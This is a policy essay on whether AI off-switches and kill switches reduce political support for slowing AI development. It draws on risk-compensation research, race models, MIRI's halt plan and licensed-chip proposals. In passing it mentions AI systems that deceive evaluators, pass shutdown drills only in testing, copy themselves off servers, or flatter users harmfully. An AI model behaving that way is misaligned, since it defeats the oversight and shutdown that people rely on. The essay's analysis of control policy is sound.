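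A projection of this kind is fragile, because any factor that made roads more dangerous after 1965 but is missing from the model will look like careless driving. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) pointed to other studies in which seat belts and the new designs had substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found that the rules had saved many lives, with little or no sign of an offset. Crandall and Graham, whose 1984 study Vrolix summarises, extended the data to 1981 and added factors such as the weight of cars and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel the lives saved inside cars.

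Peltzman's general idea is better supported than his estimate. People do sometimes trade added safety for something else they want, but the evidence that American drivers traded away all of it is weak.

### Wilde's risk homeostasis

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim. In his theory of risk homeostasis, each person has a target level of risk and adjusts their behaviour to stay near it. If a road becomes safer, drivers speed up or pay less attention until they feel as much risk as before. If the theory is right, such changes in behaviour eventually offset nearly all the benefit of every safety measure, except those that make people want less risk.

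Wilde's favourite evidence comes from Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at first, but Vrolix reports that accident rates returned to their old level within about a year. Drivers had apparently overestimated the danger and relaxed as they got used to the change. In their published debate, *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, Wilde, Robertson and Pless also discuss whether making one stretch of road safer moves accidents elsewhere.

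The Swedish episode suggests that people react to perceived risk. It doesn't show that they aim for a fixed level of risk, since drivers would also have relaxed if they had learned that the new arrangement was no more dangerous than the old one.

Long-run data are much harder for Wilde to explain. According to Science Serving Society, deaths per mile travelled in the United States were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. Wilde's theory concerns risk per hour, and cars are faster now, but no reasonable correction for speed closes a gap that large. Drivers also face far more danger at junctions than between them, so they can hardly be keeping their risk constant.

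Defenders of Wilde's theory can reply that the target level of risk has fallen. *Risk Compensation* (Masliah, 2018) reports road safety researcher Rune Elvik's objection that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, because defenders can explain unchanged accident numbers by a constant target and falling numbers by a lower one. Nobody has found a way to measure the target independently. For AI policy, the theory would imply that no off-switch could reduce the danger for long, but the road evidence gives little reason to believe that.

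### What seat-belt laws show

Seat belts allow a cleaner test of risk compensation because they protect only the people inside the car. If wearing one makes drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die. Cohen and Einav tested for this in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, using data from all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997.

Cohen and Einav first had to separate the effect of seat belts on danger from the effect of danger on seat belt use. People buckle up more where driving is risky, so a simple comparison makes belts appear to cause deaths. Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time. They then looked only at the changes in belt use that resulted from new laws, which states passed at different times for mostly political reasons. In their simple comparison, higher belt use went with more deaths among people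 outside cars, as some earlier researchers had found. This pattern disappeared once they accounted for lasting differences between states.

Cohen and Einav's main estimate is that each additional percentage point of belt use saves 136 lives a year, with no significant change in deaths outside cars. In one version of the analysis, however, laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt were associated with roughly 8% more deaths outside cars. Cohen and Einav could not explain this result, and it disappeared when they changed the form of the equation.

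The study also shows how the offset formula can mislead. The US government had expected that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav put the figure at 1,500 to 3,000. Entering these numbers in the formula gives an offset of 46% to 73%, but Cohen and Einav trace the gap to a faulty assumption in the government's forecast, not to careless driving. The same error could arise with an off-switch. If a developer promises 99% reliability and delivers 90%, whether through exaggeration or an honest mistake, the formula would show an offset even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

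*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. Laws with stronger enforcement were associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among car occupants. Most estimates show no change in deaths among people outside cars, but a few show an increase, mainly those that give more weight to populous states.

Even studies that find risk compensation usually imply a modest offset. Vrolix describes 1991 research in which Evans and Graham estimated that American seat-belt laws cut occupant deaths by about 8%. They also estimated that, in states with weaker enforcement, deaths rose by 3.4% among motorcyclists, 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists. In Cohen and Einav's data, about 35,000 people a year died inside cars and 5,000 outside them. At those levels, an 8% fall in occupant deaths would save 2,800 lives, and a 10% rise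 in deaths outside cars would add 500 deaths, offsetting about 18% of the lives saved.

### A medical case: HIV prevention

PrEP (pre-exposure prophylaxis) is medication that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. When doctors began to prescribe it, some worried that its users would give up condoms. The PROUD trial, published in 2016, tested PrEP at English clinics with 544 gay and other men who have sex with men. Half could start at once and half had to wait a year. Everyone knew which group they were in, which is necessary for testing risk compensation because people can't take more risks in response to protection they don't know they have.

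Three men in the first group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the second, a reduction of 86%. Some of the men on PrEP reported more sex without condoms, but the two groups caught other sexually transmitted infections about equally often. The 86% already includes the effect of any change in behaviour. So even if the drug would otherwise have prevented every infection, riskier behaviour offset at most about 14% of its benefit against HIV, on the trial's central estimate.

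*Give PrEP a chance* argues that the debate over PrEP should move on from risk compensation. It distinguishes compensation from disinhibition, in which people stop caring about a risk, as when they are drunk. Someone who compensates still weighs the danger but has concluded that it is smaller. A company swept up in a race to build the best model might be disinhibited, and the reliability of an off-switch would then have little effect on its decisions.

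### How large offsets usually are

On the roads, riskier driving offsets anywhere from none to more than 100% of a safety gain. Science Serving Society, which reviews 24 comparisons, finds that drivers don't measurably react to safety features they can't perceive, such as beams inside car doors, and react little to seat belts. They react more to changes they can feel in how the car handles. In one experiment, drivers chose when to cross in front of an oncoming car. Better acceleration gave them an extra half-second of safety margin, but they used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps, an offset of 74%.

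Drivers came closer to fully offsetting the benefit of anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking in an emergency stop. Researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with and without them. The two groups had about the same number of crashes, apparently because drivers with anti-lock brakes took more chances on snow and ice. Crashes in the cars with anti-lock brakes were less severe, however, so the brakes probably still did some good.

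When researchers find an offset, it is usually partial. Full and perverse offsets occur mostly where a measure gives people more confidence than protection, as the painted crossings did. Bicycle helmets mostly fit this pattern. According to *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, a meta-analysis found that they reduce injuries, with limited evidence of any harmful effect on behaviour. Yet Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, found that people took more risks in a laboratory task while wearing a helmet they thought was a mount for an eye tracker. The helmet offered no protection in the task. If this result holds up, safety equipment can affect decisions unrelated to it, which a cost-benefit calculation would not predict.

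Research on risk compensation distinguishes between measures that prevent accidents and measures that make accidents less harmful. Drivers react more to the first kind, perhaps because they notice better brakes every day but never notice a better airbag. An AI off-switch has something in common with both. It matters only after something has gone wrong, as an airbag does, but its owner can test it and see it work, as a driver can with brakes.

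### Hedlund's four conditions

In a lecture published in 2000, the injury-prevention researcher James Hedlund described risk compensation as people "using up" added safety through riskier actions. According to Vrolix, Hedlund proposed that this is more likely when people notice the safety measure, are affected by it, have a motive to change their behaviour, and have enough control to do so. Hedlund had individuals in mind, so applying his conditions to companies and legislatures is an extrapolation.

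A kill switch is highly visible once Congress debates it by name. A model's trained willingness to be shut down, known as corrigibility, is much less visible. Its developer knows about it, but most voters have never heard of it. *Perceived risk and behavioural feedback* recommends raising actual safety while changing perceived safety as little as possible, which for AI would mean building switches without publicity. That conflicts with the case for publishing test results.

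How an off-switch affects people depends on how directly they see it tested. Engineers who run shutdown drills see whether it works, and a failed drill may make them more careful. Legislators and voters lack this feedback and rely on what others tell them, so their confidence in the switch could last for years without a serious test.

AI companies have a strong motive to respond to any added safety by taking more risk, because more capable models earn more money and competitors may not wait. Legislators' motives are more mixed. Supporting a kill switch lets them act on AI without voting for a costly delay, but those whose voters fear AI may gain by supporting both the switch and the delay.

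Control is the condition that policy can change most directly. A company that decides what to train next can respond to a better switch by training something riskier. A binding conditional pause would limit that freedom, because the company would have to stop at the danger threshold however much it trusted its switch. Nobody can similarly bind legislators, who can drop a bill whenever they like.

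On this reading, developers meet all four conditions unless regulation limits their choices. That makes some risk compensation likely, but Hedlund's list does not indicate how much.

### Three cases

A lab engages in risk compensation if it trains a riskier model because its engineers are confident they can stop it, provided that the lab would itself suffer if the switch failed. Its decision depends on how reliable it thinks the switch is, so a failed drill should make it take less risk. The lab might keep every existing precaution and still add risk by training a more powerful model sooner. Trout's distinction between care and activity applies here, because a driver can likewise add risk by driving less carefully or by driving more miles. A policy that checks only how carefully a lab handles each model would miss the added danger.

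A lab might train a dangerous model because it would pay for only a small part of any damage. This is moral hazard, and it could happen without an off-switch. Learning that a switch had failed a test would do little to change the lab's decision, but making the lab liable for more of the harm, or requiring it to buy suitable insurance, might change it a great deal. A switch would add to the moral hazard only if it shifted costs away from the lab, for example under a law that shielded companies from lawsuits once they had installed one.

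A single decision could involve both risk compensation and moral hazard. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) suggests that developers may weaken the checks that prevent an AI agent's mistakes if software can automatically undo those mistakes, since each one then seems to do little harm. The paper treats moral hazard and risk compensation as the same effect, but its example contains both, because the developer believes mistakes do less damage and other people bear the harm from many of the mistakes that remain. The paper presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured in working systems.

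In the third case, political crowding-out, a legislator who would have voted for a pause stops supporting it because a switch exists. Only this case directly concerns political support. The other two affect it indirectly at most, for instance if a lab's added risk-taking alarms voters. A legislator who always opposed the pause and now cites the switch as a convenient reason is not an example of crowding-out, because they have not withdrawn any support.

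The size of the political effect can't be estimated from evidence about drivers and patients, because a legislator doesn't operate the switch, gets no feedback from it and is deciding how much risk other people will run. The offset formula still applies if the loss includes whatever the abandoned policy would have achieved. Researchers have studied the political effect more directly in experiments on climate policy.

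In a hypothetical case, a switch would prevent 4 units of expected harm and a pause would prevent another 3. If the switch lowers the chance of a pause from 50% to 30%, that drop adds 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 units of expected harm, offsetting 15% of the switch's benefit. If the pause would instead prevent another 30 units, the same drop adds 6 units, or 150% of the benefit, so the switch would do net harm even if it worked as promised.

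## The argument that off-switches weaken support for slowing

Anyone who expects an AI off-switch to do net harm by weakening support for a slowdown has to defend four premises:

1. Support for slowing AI rests largely on the fear that nobody could stop a dangerous system.
2. A credible off-switch reduces that fear.
3. Reduced fear lowers support for slowing, and not only for other safety measures.
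4. The slowing lost in this way would have prevented more harm than the switch does.

The first three premises are predictions about what people will do. Someone could accept all three and still welcome the off-switch, because only the fourth gives a reason to think the outcome is bad.

### What supporters of slowing are afraid of

Fear of losing control plays a large part in some prominent cases for slowing, including MIRI's and Amodei's, but other supporters have different worries. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher whom Shapira interviewed in *AI Alignment Research Could Get Us*, supports a pause although he is relatively unworried about a rogue superintelligence. He worries more that a handful of companies will gain enormous power and that everyone else will gradually lose theirs. An off-switch controlled by those companies would do little to reassure him.

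Casper's examples of recent failures show why the public might feel the same way. In 2025 a version of ChatGPT flattered its users so much that it sometimes coached them towards suicide. Around the turn of 2026, the chatbot Grok let people make nude images of others. The companies could have switched off either system at any time. A parent who wants to slow AI because of cases like these, or a worker who expects to lose their job, has little reason to change their mind if Congress passes a shutdown law.

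One reply is that legislators can address these worries without slowing AI development, by offering parents age limits and rules on what chatbots may do, and workers retraining. The fear that the next system will be impossible to stop is harder to address without slowing.

The argument also works if only a minority of supporters have this fear, as long as their votes are decisive. Suppose a bill to slow AI needs 218 votes in the House and has 230, 20 of them from members who mainly fear losing control. If 13 of those 20 change their minds, the bill fails, even though more than 90% of its original supporters had other reasons. The first premise is therefore more plausible as a claim about a decisive minority than about most supporters.

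### Whether a credible switch would reassure people

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes several ways technical safety work could give regulators or the public a false sense of security. For example, people may think a safeguard has worked when it only appears to have. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. Similarly, a model that stops on command in every drill might have learned to stop only in drills.

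A safeguard may also work on current systems and fail on later ones. Guest and colleagues suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft released its Bing chatbot (Sydney) without using existing training methods to make it less blatantly misaligned. The chatbot did little harm and made more people aware of the problem. Using those methods could have hidden the problem without solving it for more capable systems. An off-switch could have a similar effect if operators used it to end a series of small incidents within minutes. Each shutdown would prevent some harm but might also prevent the "warning shot" that could persuade governments to pause.

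The third route is safety-washing, in which companies do safety work mainly to look responsible. An off-switch suits this purpose well because it is easy to describe and hard for outsiders to test.

A kill switch could also make people more afraid. If a government requires kill switches, voters may conclude that officials expect to need them. The most fearful people may also be the hardest to reassure, since anyone who agrees with Hinton that a kill switch will fail in the long run has no reason to relax when a company installs one.

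But the second premise doesn't require everyone to be reassured. Moderately worried people are the most likely to change their votes, and many of them will know about the switch only from headlines. They may feel more alarmed while Congress debates the law and less alarmed once it has been in force for a few years without a disaster. This is a guess, but experiments on other technologies offer some evidence about which reaction is stronger.

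Guest and colleagues also recommend that developers keep the ability to change or withdraw a model after release, in case they have misjudged its safety. This ability is a kind of off-switch, and it can either protect against overconfidence or encourage it. It protects only if developers are as careful before release as they would have been without it.

### Why slowing might be the first measure to go

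Support for slowing AI is more vulnerable to a loss of fear than support for most other safety measures, because slowing AI costs more. Suppose a legislator supports any measure that prevents more harm than it costs. Audits cost 1 unit and prevent 3 units of harm, while a slowdown costs 10 and prevents 16, so the legislator supports both. If an off-switch halves the danger that each measure addresses, the audits prevent 1.5 units of harm, which is still more than they cost. The slowdown prevents only 8, which is less than its cost of 10, so the legislator stops supporting it.

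Dropping the slowdown is reasonable if the switch works. If the legislator wrongly believes that the switch halves the danger, the slowdown would still have prevented 16 units, and dropping it is a mistake. The effect also depends on how strong the case for slowing was before the switch. A slowdown that would have prevented 40 units without the switch would still be justified after the switch had halved the danger.

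One objection to the third premise is that many people's views on slowing have little to do with how afraid they are. Grace (2022) collected the reasons that people worried about extinction from AI gave for not trying to slow it in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Some thought that careful developers would lose an arms race to reckless ones. Others thought it impossible to coordinate the whole world, or didn't want to fall out with friends who worked on making AI more capable. A switch can't reduce support for slowing among these people, because they already reject slowing even though they believe the danger is great.

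A related objection is that legislators can vote for both a switch and a slowdown, as they can for seat belts and speed limits. They can, but Congress has limited time for AI bills, so a kill-switch bill could displace a stricter one even if nobody has become less afraid. That would make a slowdown less likely without confirming the third premise, and anyone looking for evidence of crowding-out would have to distinguish competition for legislative time from reduced fear.

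### When the lost slowdown would matter more than the switch

Critics of slowing reject the fourth premise because they doubt that a slowdown would prevent much harm. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that supporters of slowing "cannot articulate any mechanism or reason" why it would lead to more care and better decisions. The essay makes one exception, for MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's plan to wait until scientists can enhance human intelligence. Grace lists other doubts. Safety researchers may learn most just before dangerous systems arrive, in which case an early delay would achieve little. Advanced AI might also reduce other threats to humanity, so delaying it could leave people exposed to those threats for longer.

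Amodei argues that pacing would give researchers more time to study models that are strong enough to learn from. This supports slowing at a particular stage, so an off-switch would do less harm by weakening support for a badly timed delay than for a well-timed one.

Grace also criticises the habit of treating any delay that can't last for ever as worthless. A slowdown and a switch each have a finite benefit, and the fourth premise depends on which benefit is larger, after allowing for the chance that the slowdown would have happened anyway.

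An example with invented numbers shows how to compare them. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and a slowdown would cut it by 80%, to 2%. Without a switch, the chance of a slowdown is 40%, so the overall risk is

0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.8%.

The switch lowers the chance of a slowdown to 15%. The risk before anyone uses the switch is then

0.15 × 2% + 0.85 × 10% = 8.8%,

and a switch that works half the time reduces this to 4.4%. The world is safer with the switch, even though a slowdown has become much less likely.

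| Situation | Chance of a slowdown | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No switch | 40% | 6.8% |
| Switch works half the time and doesn't affect politics | 40% | 3.4% |
| Switch works half the time and reduces support for slowing | 15% | 4.4% |
| As above, but half the risk comes from systems no switch can stop | 15% | 6.6% |
| Switch never works, but people trust it | 15% | 8.8% |

A switch that works half the time would lower the risk by 3.4 percentage points if there were no political reaction. The reaction reduces that benefit by 29%, to 2.4 points.

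The switch breaks even when 8.8% × (1 − *r*) = 6.8%, where *r* is its reliability, which gives *r* ≈ 23%. On these numbers, the fourth premise is true if and only if the switch is less reliable than that.

More generally, let *c* be the share of the risk that a slowdown removes, *s*₀ the chance of a slowdown without the switch, and *s*₁ the chance with it. The break-even reliability is

*r* = *c*(*s*₀ − *s*₁) ÷ (1 − *c* × *s*₁).

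The reliability a switch needs to be worth having, *r*, is highest when the switch rules out a slowdown, which makes *s*₁ zero and *r* equal to *c* × *s*₀. In the example, that is 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%. If a slowdown had been 90% likely without the switch, *r* would be 72%. If it had been only 5% likely, any switch that worked more than 4% of the time would be worth having. The argument against off-switches is therefore strongest where a slowdown would probably have happened without one.

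The break-even point also rises if some of the risk comes from systems that no switch can stop, such as stolen copies running on unknown machines. If such systems account for half the risk, the switch must work about 45% of the time on the other half to break even. If they account for more than about 77%, even a perfect switch leaves the world worse off.

An off-switch can increase risk if people overestimate how well it works. Suppose they believe it works 90% of the time when it actually works 20% of the time, and this belief lowers the chance of a slowdown to 15%. The risk is then 8.8% × 0.8, or about 7.0%, slightly higher than with no switch.

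These sums count only catastrophes. Including the benefits of AI that a slowdown would delay would strengthen the case for the switch, while including job losses and the concentration of power would strengthen the case for the slowdown.

### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures could make AI more dangerous even when they work as intended. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, but she would still fall eventually. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, while a fall from higher up could kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

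Their argument about AI has the same structure:

- AI will at some point suffer a serious safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures increase the power that we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
- Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

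If all four premises are true, nobody should make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant has to reject at least one premise. The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments, for instance, doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

Suppose AI's power grows by one unit a year, and the damage from a failure equals the square of that power. A failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. If a safety measure delays the failure until year 8, the failure does 64 units of damage.

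Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of response. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety could improve faster than the danger grows. It isn't enough for disasters to become rarer, since on this argument a longer wait only makes the next one worse. Optimism faces three difficulties:

- **Bottlenecking:** every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as programmers, regulators or "physical devices to shut down power".
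- **The perfection barrier:** near-perfect safety requires ever finer control, whereas causing damage requires no precision at all. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board.
- **Equilibrium fluctuation:** AI might help to make itself safer, so that safety and danger grow together. There would still be random periods when danger was ahead, and a later lapse would do more damage.

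Holists look beyond the first failure. Some expect people to learn from it, while others think AI's benefits will outweigh even a catastrophe. A third group says that if disaster is coming anyway, we should at least prevent the smaller harms that come before it. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should obviously do so, even though the first attack will then be the larger one on the town.

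In reply, Cappelen and colleagues argue that institutions may learn too slowly and that AI's long-term benefits are very uncertain. They also suggest that preventing smaller harms could bring the final disaster closer, because AI that seems safe will attract more funding and developers will build dangerous systems sooner. This resembles the worry that off-switches weaken support for slowing, except that the people reassured are investors rather than voters.

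The third response, mitigation, is to assume that failures will happen and try to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues put Orseau and Armstrong's safe interruptibility in this category, and most off-switches belong there too. In the numerical example, a switch that prevented 70% of the damage would reduce the failure in year 8 from 64 units to about 19, less than the 25 units from an early failure with no safety measures.

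Cappelen and colleagues doubt that mitigation can be that effective against very powerful AI. It faces the same three difficulties, and some damage, such as deaths, cannot be undone. Mitigation could also make the timing of failures less predictable, which can raise the average damage. A failure certain to happen in year 5 does 25 units of damage, but one equally likely in year 2 or year 8 does 34 units on average, even though the average date is the same. Cappelen and colleagues are more sympathetic to measures that both prevent and soften a fall, such as handles fixed to the rock, which the climber can also grab on her way down. An off-switch that stopped small malfunctions before they grew might work this way.

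The first premise is the easiest to doubt. If safety research has a fair chance of preventing a serious failure, postponing the failure gives that research time to succeed. The comparison with the climber also assumes that an early fall keeps her closer to the ground, but a developer whose model fails early will usually repair it and carry on. An early failure therefore reduces the later danger only if it changes what people do, such as by persuading them to slow down. And if governments could stop the climb, chalk would be less of a problem, because the climber could use it and still stop at a safe height. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument.

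### How competition can cancel a safety improvement

Unlike the climber, AI companies have rivals. In a 2022 working paper, Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled competing developers who have to trade safety against performance. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* introduces the model with a puzzle in which researchers make a breakthrough that lets every company make its AI systems safer at little cost, yet a few years later the systems they release are just as risky as before.

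Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains how a safety breakthrough can fail to make AI safer. Each level of safety allows a certain maximum performance, and a developer that accepts more risk can build a more capable system, provided it avoids a disaster. After the breakthrough, developers could keep the same performance and be safer. But if they are trying to outdo their rivals, they may instead build more capable systems at the old level of risk.

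A much simpler contest than theirs shows the mechanism. Two developers each choose how much risk of disaster to run, and each percentage point of risk adds one unit of performance. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the combined performance, but it gets nothing if its own system causes a disaster. The table shows one developer's prospects when its rival runs a one-in-three risk. It leaves out the chance that the rival's system causes a disaster, because that chance is the same in every row.

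| Risk the developer runs | Chance of winning the contest | Chance of avoiding a disaster | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37.5% | 80% | 30% |
| 33% | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 30% |

The developer does best by matching its rival, so both run a risk of one in three and reach about 33 units of performance.

If both developers now get an off-switch that prevents half of all disasters, and they don't react, the risk from each falls to about 17%. But each point of risk now yields two units of performance instead of one. Because this applies to both developers, the table stays the same, and each again chooses a risk of one in three, which offsets the switch's entire reduction in risk and gives each about 67 units of performance.

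The offset is smaller if developers can't raise performance that far. If nobody can build a system above 40 units, both developers stop there and each runs a 20% risk, so the offset is only 20%. If the limit had been 30 units all along, both would have reached it before the switch arrived, and the switch would have halved the risk with no offset.

Modeling Cooperation concludes from limits of this kind that safety improvements may be most useful when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already pushing performance as far as they can. Companies that are holding back for safety's sake can still take more risk, and a small improvement may only encourage them to do so. An improvement can even increase the total risk, but only if it works equally well at every level of performance and a particular formula determines the winner. Modeling Cooperation considers this combination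 highly unlikely in practice.

Off-switches may well become less reliable as AI systems become more capable. A developer that understood this would have a reason to hold back, because building a more powerful system would weaken the switch's protection. But a developer would take more risk than it intended if it wrongly assumed the switch would keep working.

Later models give developers different choices. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide their spending between safety and performance, and studies how the price of computing power affects that division. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing the same risk of disaster. The firms can race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. In such a model,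 an off-switch that firms trusted could lower the risk they perceive and so prolong a race that they would otherwise have ended.

Real people may pay less attention to the level of risk than these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people choosing between safe and unsafe development responded mainly to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or their position in the race. As its title indicates, falling behind led people to make unsafe choices. A company that is falling behind might take the same risks with or without an off-switch.

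A safety improvement can also do harm when the developer has no competitors. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough that its developer wants to release it but too dangerous for the release to benefit society. Suppose the release would earn the developer $10 billion and bring everyone else $10 billion in total. A catastrophe would cost $1,000 billion, of which the developer would bear $50 billion. The developer wants to release the system if the risk is below 20%, but society benefits only if the risk is below 2%. If a switch cuts the risk from 30% to 10%, the developer releases a system it would otherwise have held back, and society faces an expected net loss of $80 billion.

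Guest and colleagues point out that regulators and the public can also push society into this valley, because they influence whether a company releases a system. A regulator who knew exactly how reliable the switch was might allow a release at 10% that they would have blocked at 30%.

Developers' reactions make the fourth premise easier to satisfy. In the earlier example, the switch changed only the chance of a slowdown, and it broke even if it worked about 23% of the time. If the switch also encouraged developers to build systems that raised the initial risk from 10% to 15%, it would have to work about 48% of the time to break even.

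### The wider debate about safety research

Researchers have worried for several years that AI safety work in general could have similar effects. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warned that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire and urged researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability. In the essay *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that no technical field is certain to help humanity, because the outcome depends on who uses its ideas and how.

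Casper goes further than either. He told Shapira that he would probably press a button to halt research on aligning superhuman systems with their creators' goals. He compares that research's effects to the Jevons paradox, the argument that more efficient steam engines could increase total coal consumption because people would use them more. Similarly, if companies can build powerful AI with less risk, or think they can, they may build more of it. He also believes alignment research gives companies an excuse to move fast while ignoring the dangers created by their own business models.

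Casper makes an exception for work that only removes capabilities from a system. He would therefore probably object to research on making a superhuman system accept shutdown, because it helps companies build such systems, but he might not object to a power cut-off in a data centre. Shapira, who also supports a pause, replied that campaigners already have enough to explain without telling the public that alignment researchers do harm. This is an objection to Casper's strategy and doesn't settle whether he is right about the effects of the research.

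In online AI safety forums, many people disagree with Casper. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would* urges safety researchers to stop worrying that their work will speed up AI and to focus on reducing the risk. One reply is that speeding up AI adds to the risk, because it leaves less time for safety research and for better laws and institutions.

Defenders of safety research also point out how few people do it. Suppose that for every safety researcher, ten equally able people work on making AI more capable. If all the safety researchers switched sides, capabilities would advance only about 10% faster, but safety research would end. So their accidental contributions to capabilities are probably small compared with what the world would lose without their work. This is a good answer to the complaint that safety research produces insights that help companies build stronger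 models, but a weaker one to the argument about off-switches, because a single successful switch could change what many companies and politicians are willing to do, however few people worked on it.

Another reply is that people can respond to a safety improvement by taking more risks only if they were holding back. If companies are already building the most powerful systems they can, a better off-switch can't make them much more reckless. That could change if future systems were dangerous enough for companies to hesitate to build them. Some safety research also makes people more cautious, for example when a test shows that a model is more dangerous than its developer thought.

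Guest and colleagues think that governments and other institutions can manage the risks of a false sense of security and of the dangerous valley well enough to keep alignment work highly beneficial. Their recommendations include outside audits, licences for developing or releasing risky models, and limits on who can obtain large amounts of computing power. Several of these measures could slow AI development, so if the third premise is right, a credible off-switch would weaken support for some of the policies meant to control its side effects.

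## The argument that off-switches make slowing easier

Some of the people who most want to slow AI also ask for off-switches. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, submitted its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) to the White House. It asked for a moratorium on AI systems that could escape human control and a mandatory off-switch in all advanced systems. FLI evidently doesn't expect its request for off-switches to undermine its request for a moratorium.

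An off-switch could help a slowdown in four ways. Building it could supply the chip tracking, monitoring and legal powers that a pause would need. It could win over people who don't yet favour a pause. Public debate about it could make people more aware of the danger, and a failed test would be evidence for stopping. But a switch could also reassure some people, so its overall effect on slowing depends on whether these benefits outweigh that reassurance and on what kind of switch people build.

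### MIRI's "Off Switch and Halt"

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out the plan that MIRI's technical governance team prefers. Governments would first locate the world's AI chips, arrange to monitor their use, and decide who may order a stop, which could be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. The switch would have several levels, so governments could stop one kind of activity for a limited time without shutting down the whole industry.

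If governments then used the switch, the halt would have up to three stages:

1. **Acute risk mitigation.** Governments and companies deal with an emergency, such as an AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's servers. They can skip this stage if they act before an emergency.
2. **A short-term pause.** Dangerous development stops for months or years. The United States could pause alone at first if its lead over China were large enough. Otherwise China would have to pause too. Governments use the time to negotiate and to build ways of checking on each other.
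3. **A long-term moratorium.** The halt continues until researchers understand AI well enough to proceed safely.

The plan relies on chips because training a frontier model takes many of them, they are hard to hide and easy to count, and few companies can make them. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that this advantage may not last, since better algorithms could reduce the number of chips needed and more countries could learn to make their own.

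They also accept that there is no consensus for a halt, so they mainly ask that humanity "preserve the option". The infrastructure could take years to build, but a disaster could create the political will for a halt within days. Governments that doubt the risk of extinction could still want the infrastructure to defend against terrorism or the spread of dangerous capabilities.

In this plan, the power to shut down a rogue system is part of only the first stage, and Barnett and Scher call such measures insufficient on their own. A lasting halt would require much more. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes limits on the computing power used for training, chip tracking, checks on how the chips are used, and bans on research that leads towards superintelligence.

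### Chips that need a licence

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes hardware that could serve both as an off-switch and as a way to enforce a pause. Every high-performance data-centre AI chip would have a security module that checks that the chip is running approved, up-to-date software and, where the rules require one, that it has a valid operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence key periodically. If the key expired, the module would stop the chip from working.

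Many chips already contain parts of this system, but their makers did not design them to resist a determined owner with physical access. In 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to add adequate security. Governments would also need a register of chip owners and, in some places, inspectors to look for tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and found that engineers had barely examined the ones that policy proposals rely on.

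Most off-switches do nothing until somebody decides to stop, whereas an expiring licence requires somebody to decide to continue. FLI's 2025 submission compares this to a dead-man's switch, and also proposes disabling chips that leave an approved area. With expiring licences, a deadlocked government would halt AI by default, at least on paper. In practice, companies with billions of dollars at stake would press officials to make renewal automatic.

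CNAS designed the system mainly to enforce export controls, not to slow AI development. It suggested rewarding chip makers that built the system by relaxing some of those controls. Chip makers might then sell more AI chips abroad, so development could speed up years before anyone used the licences to slow it.

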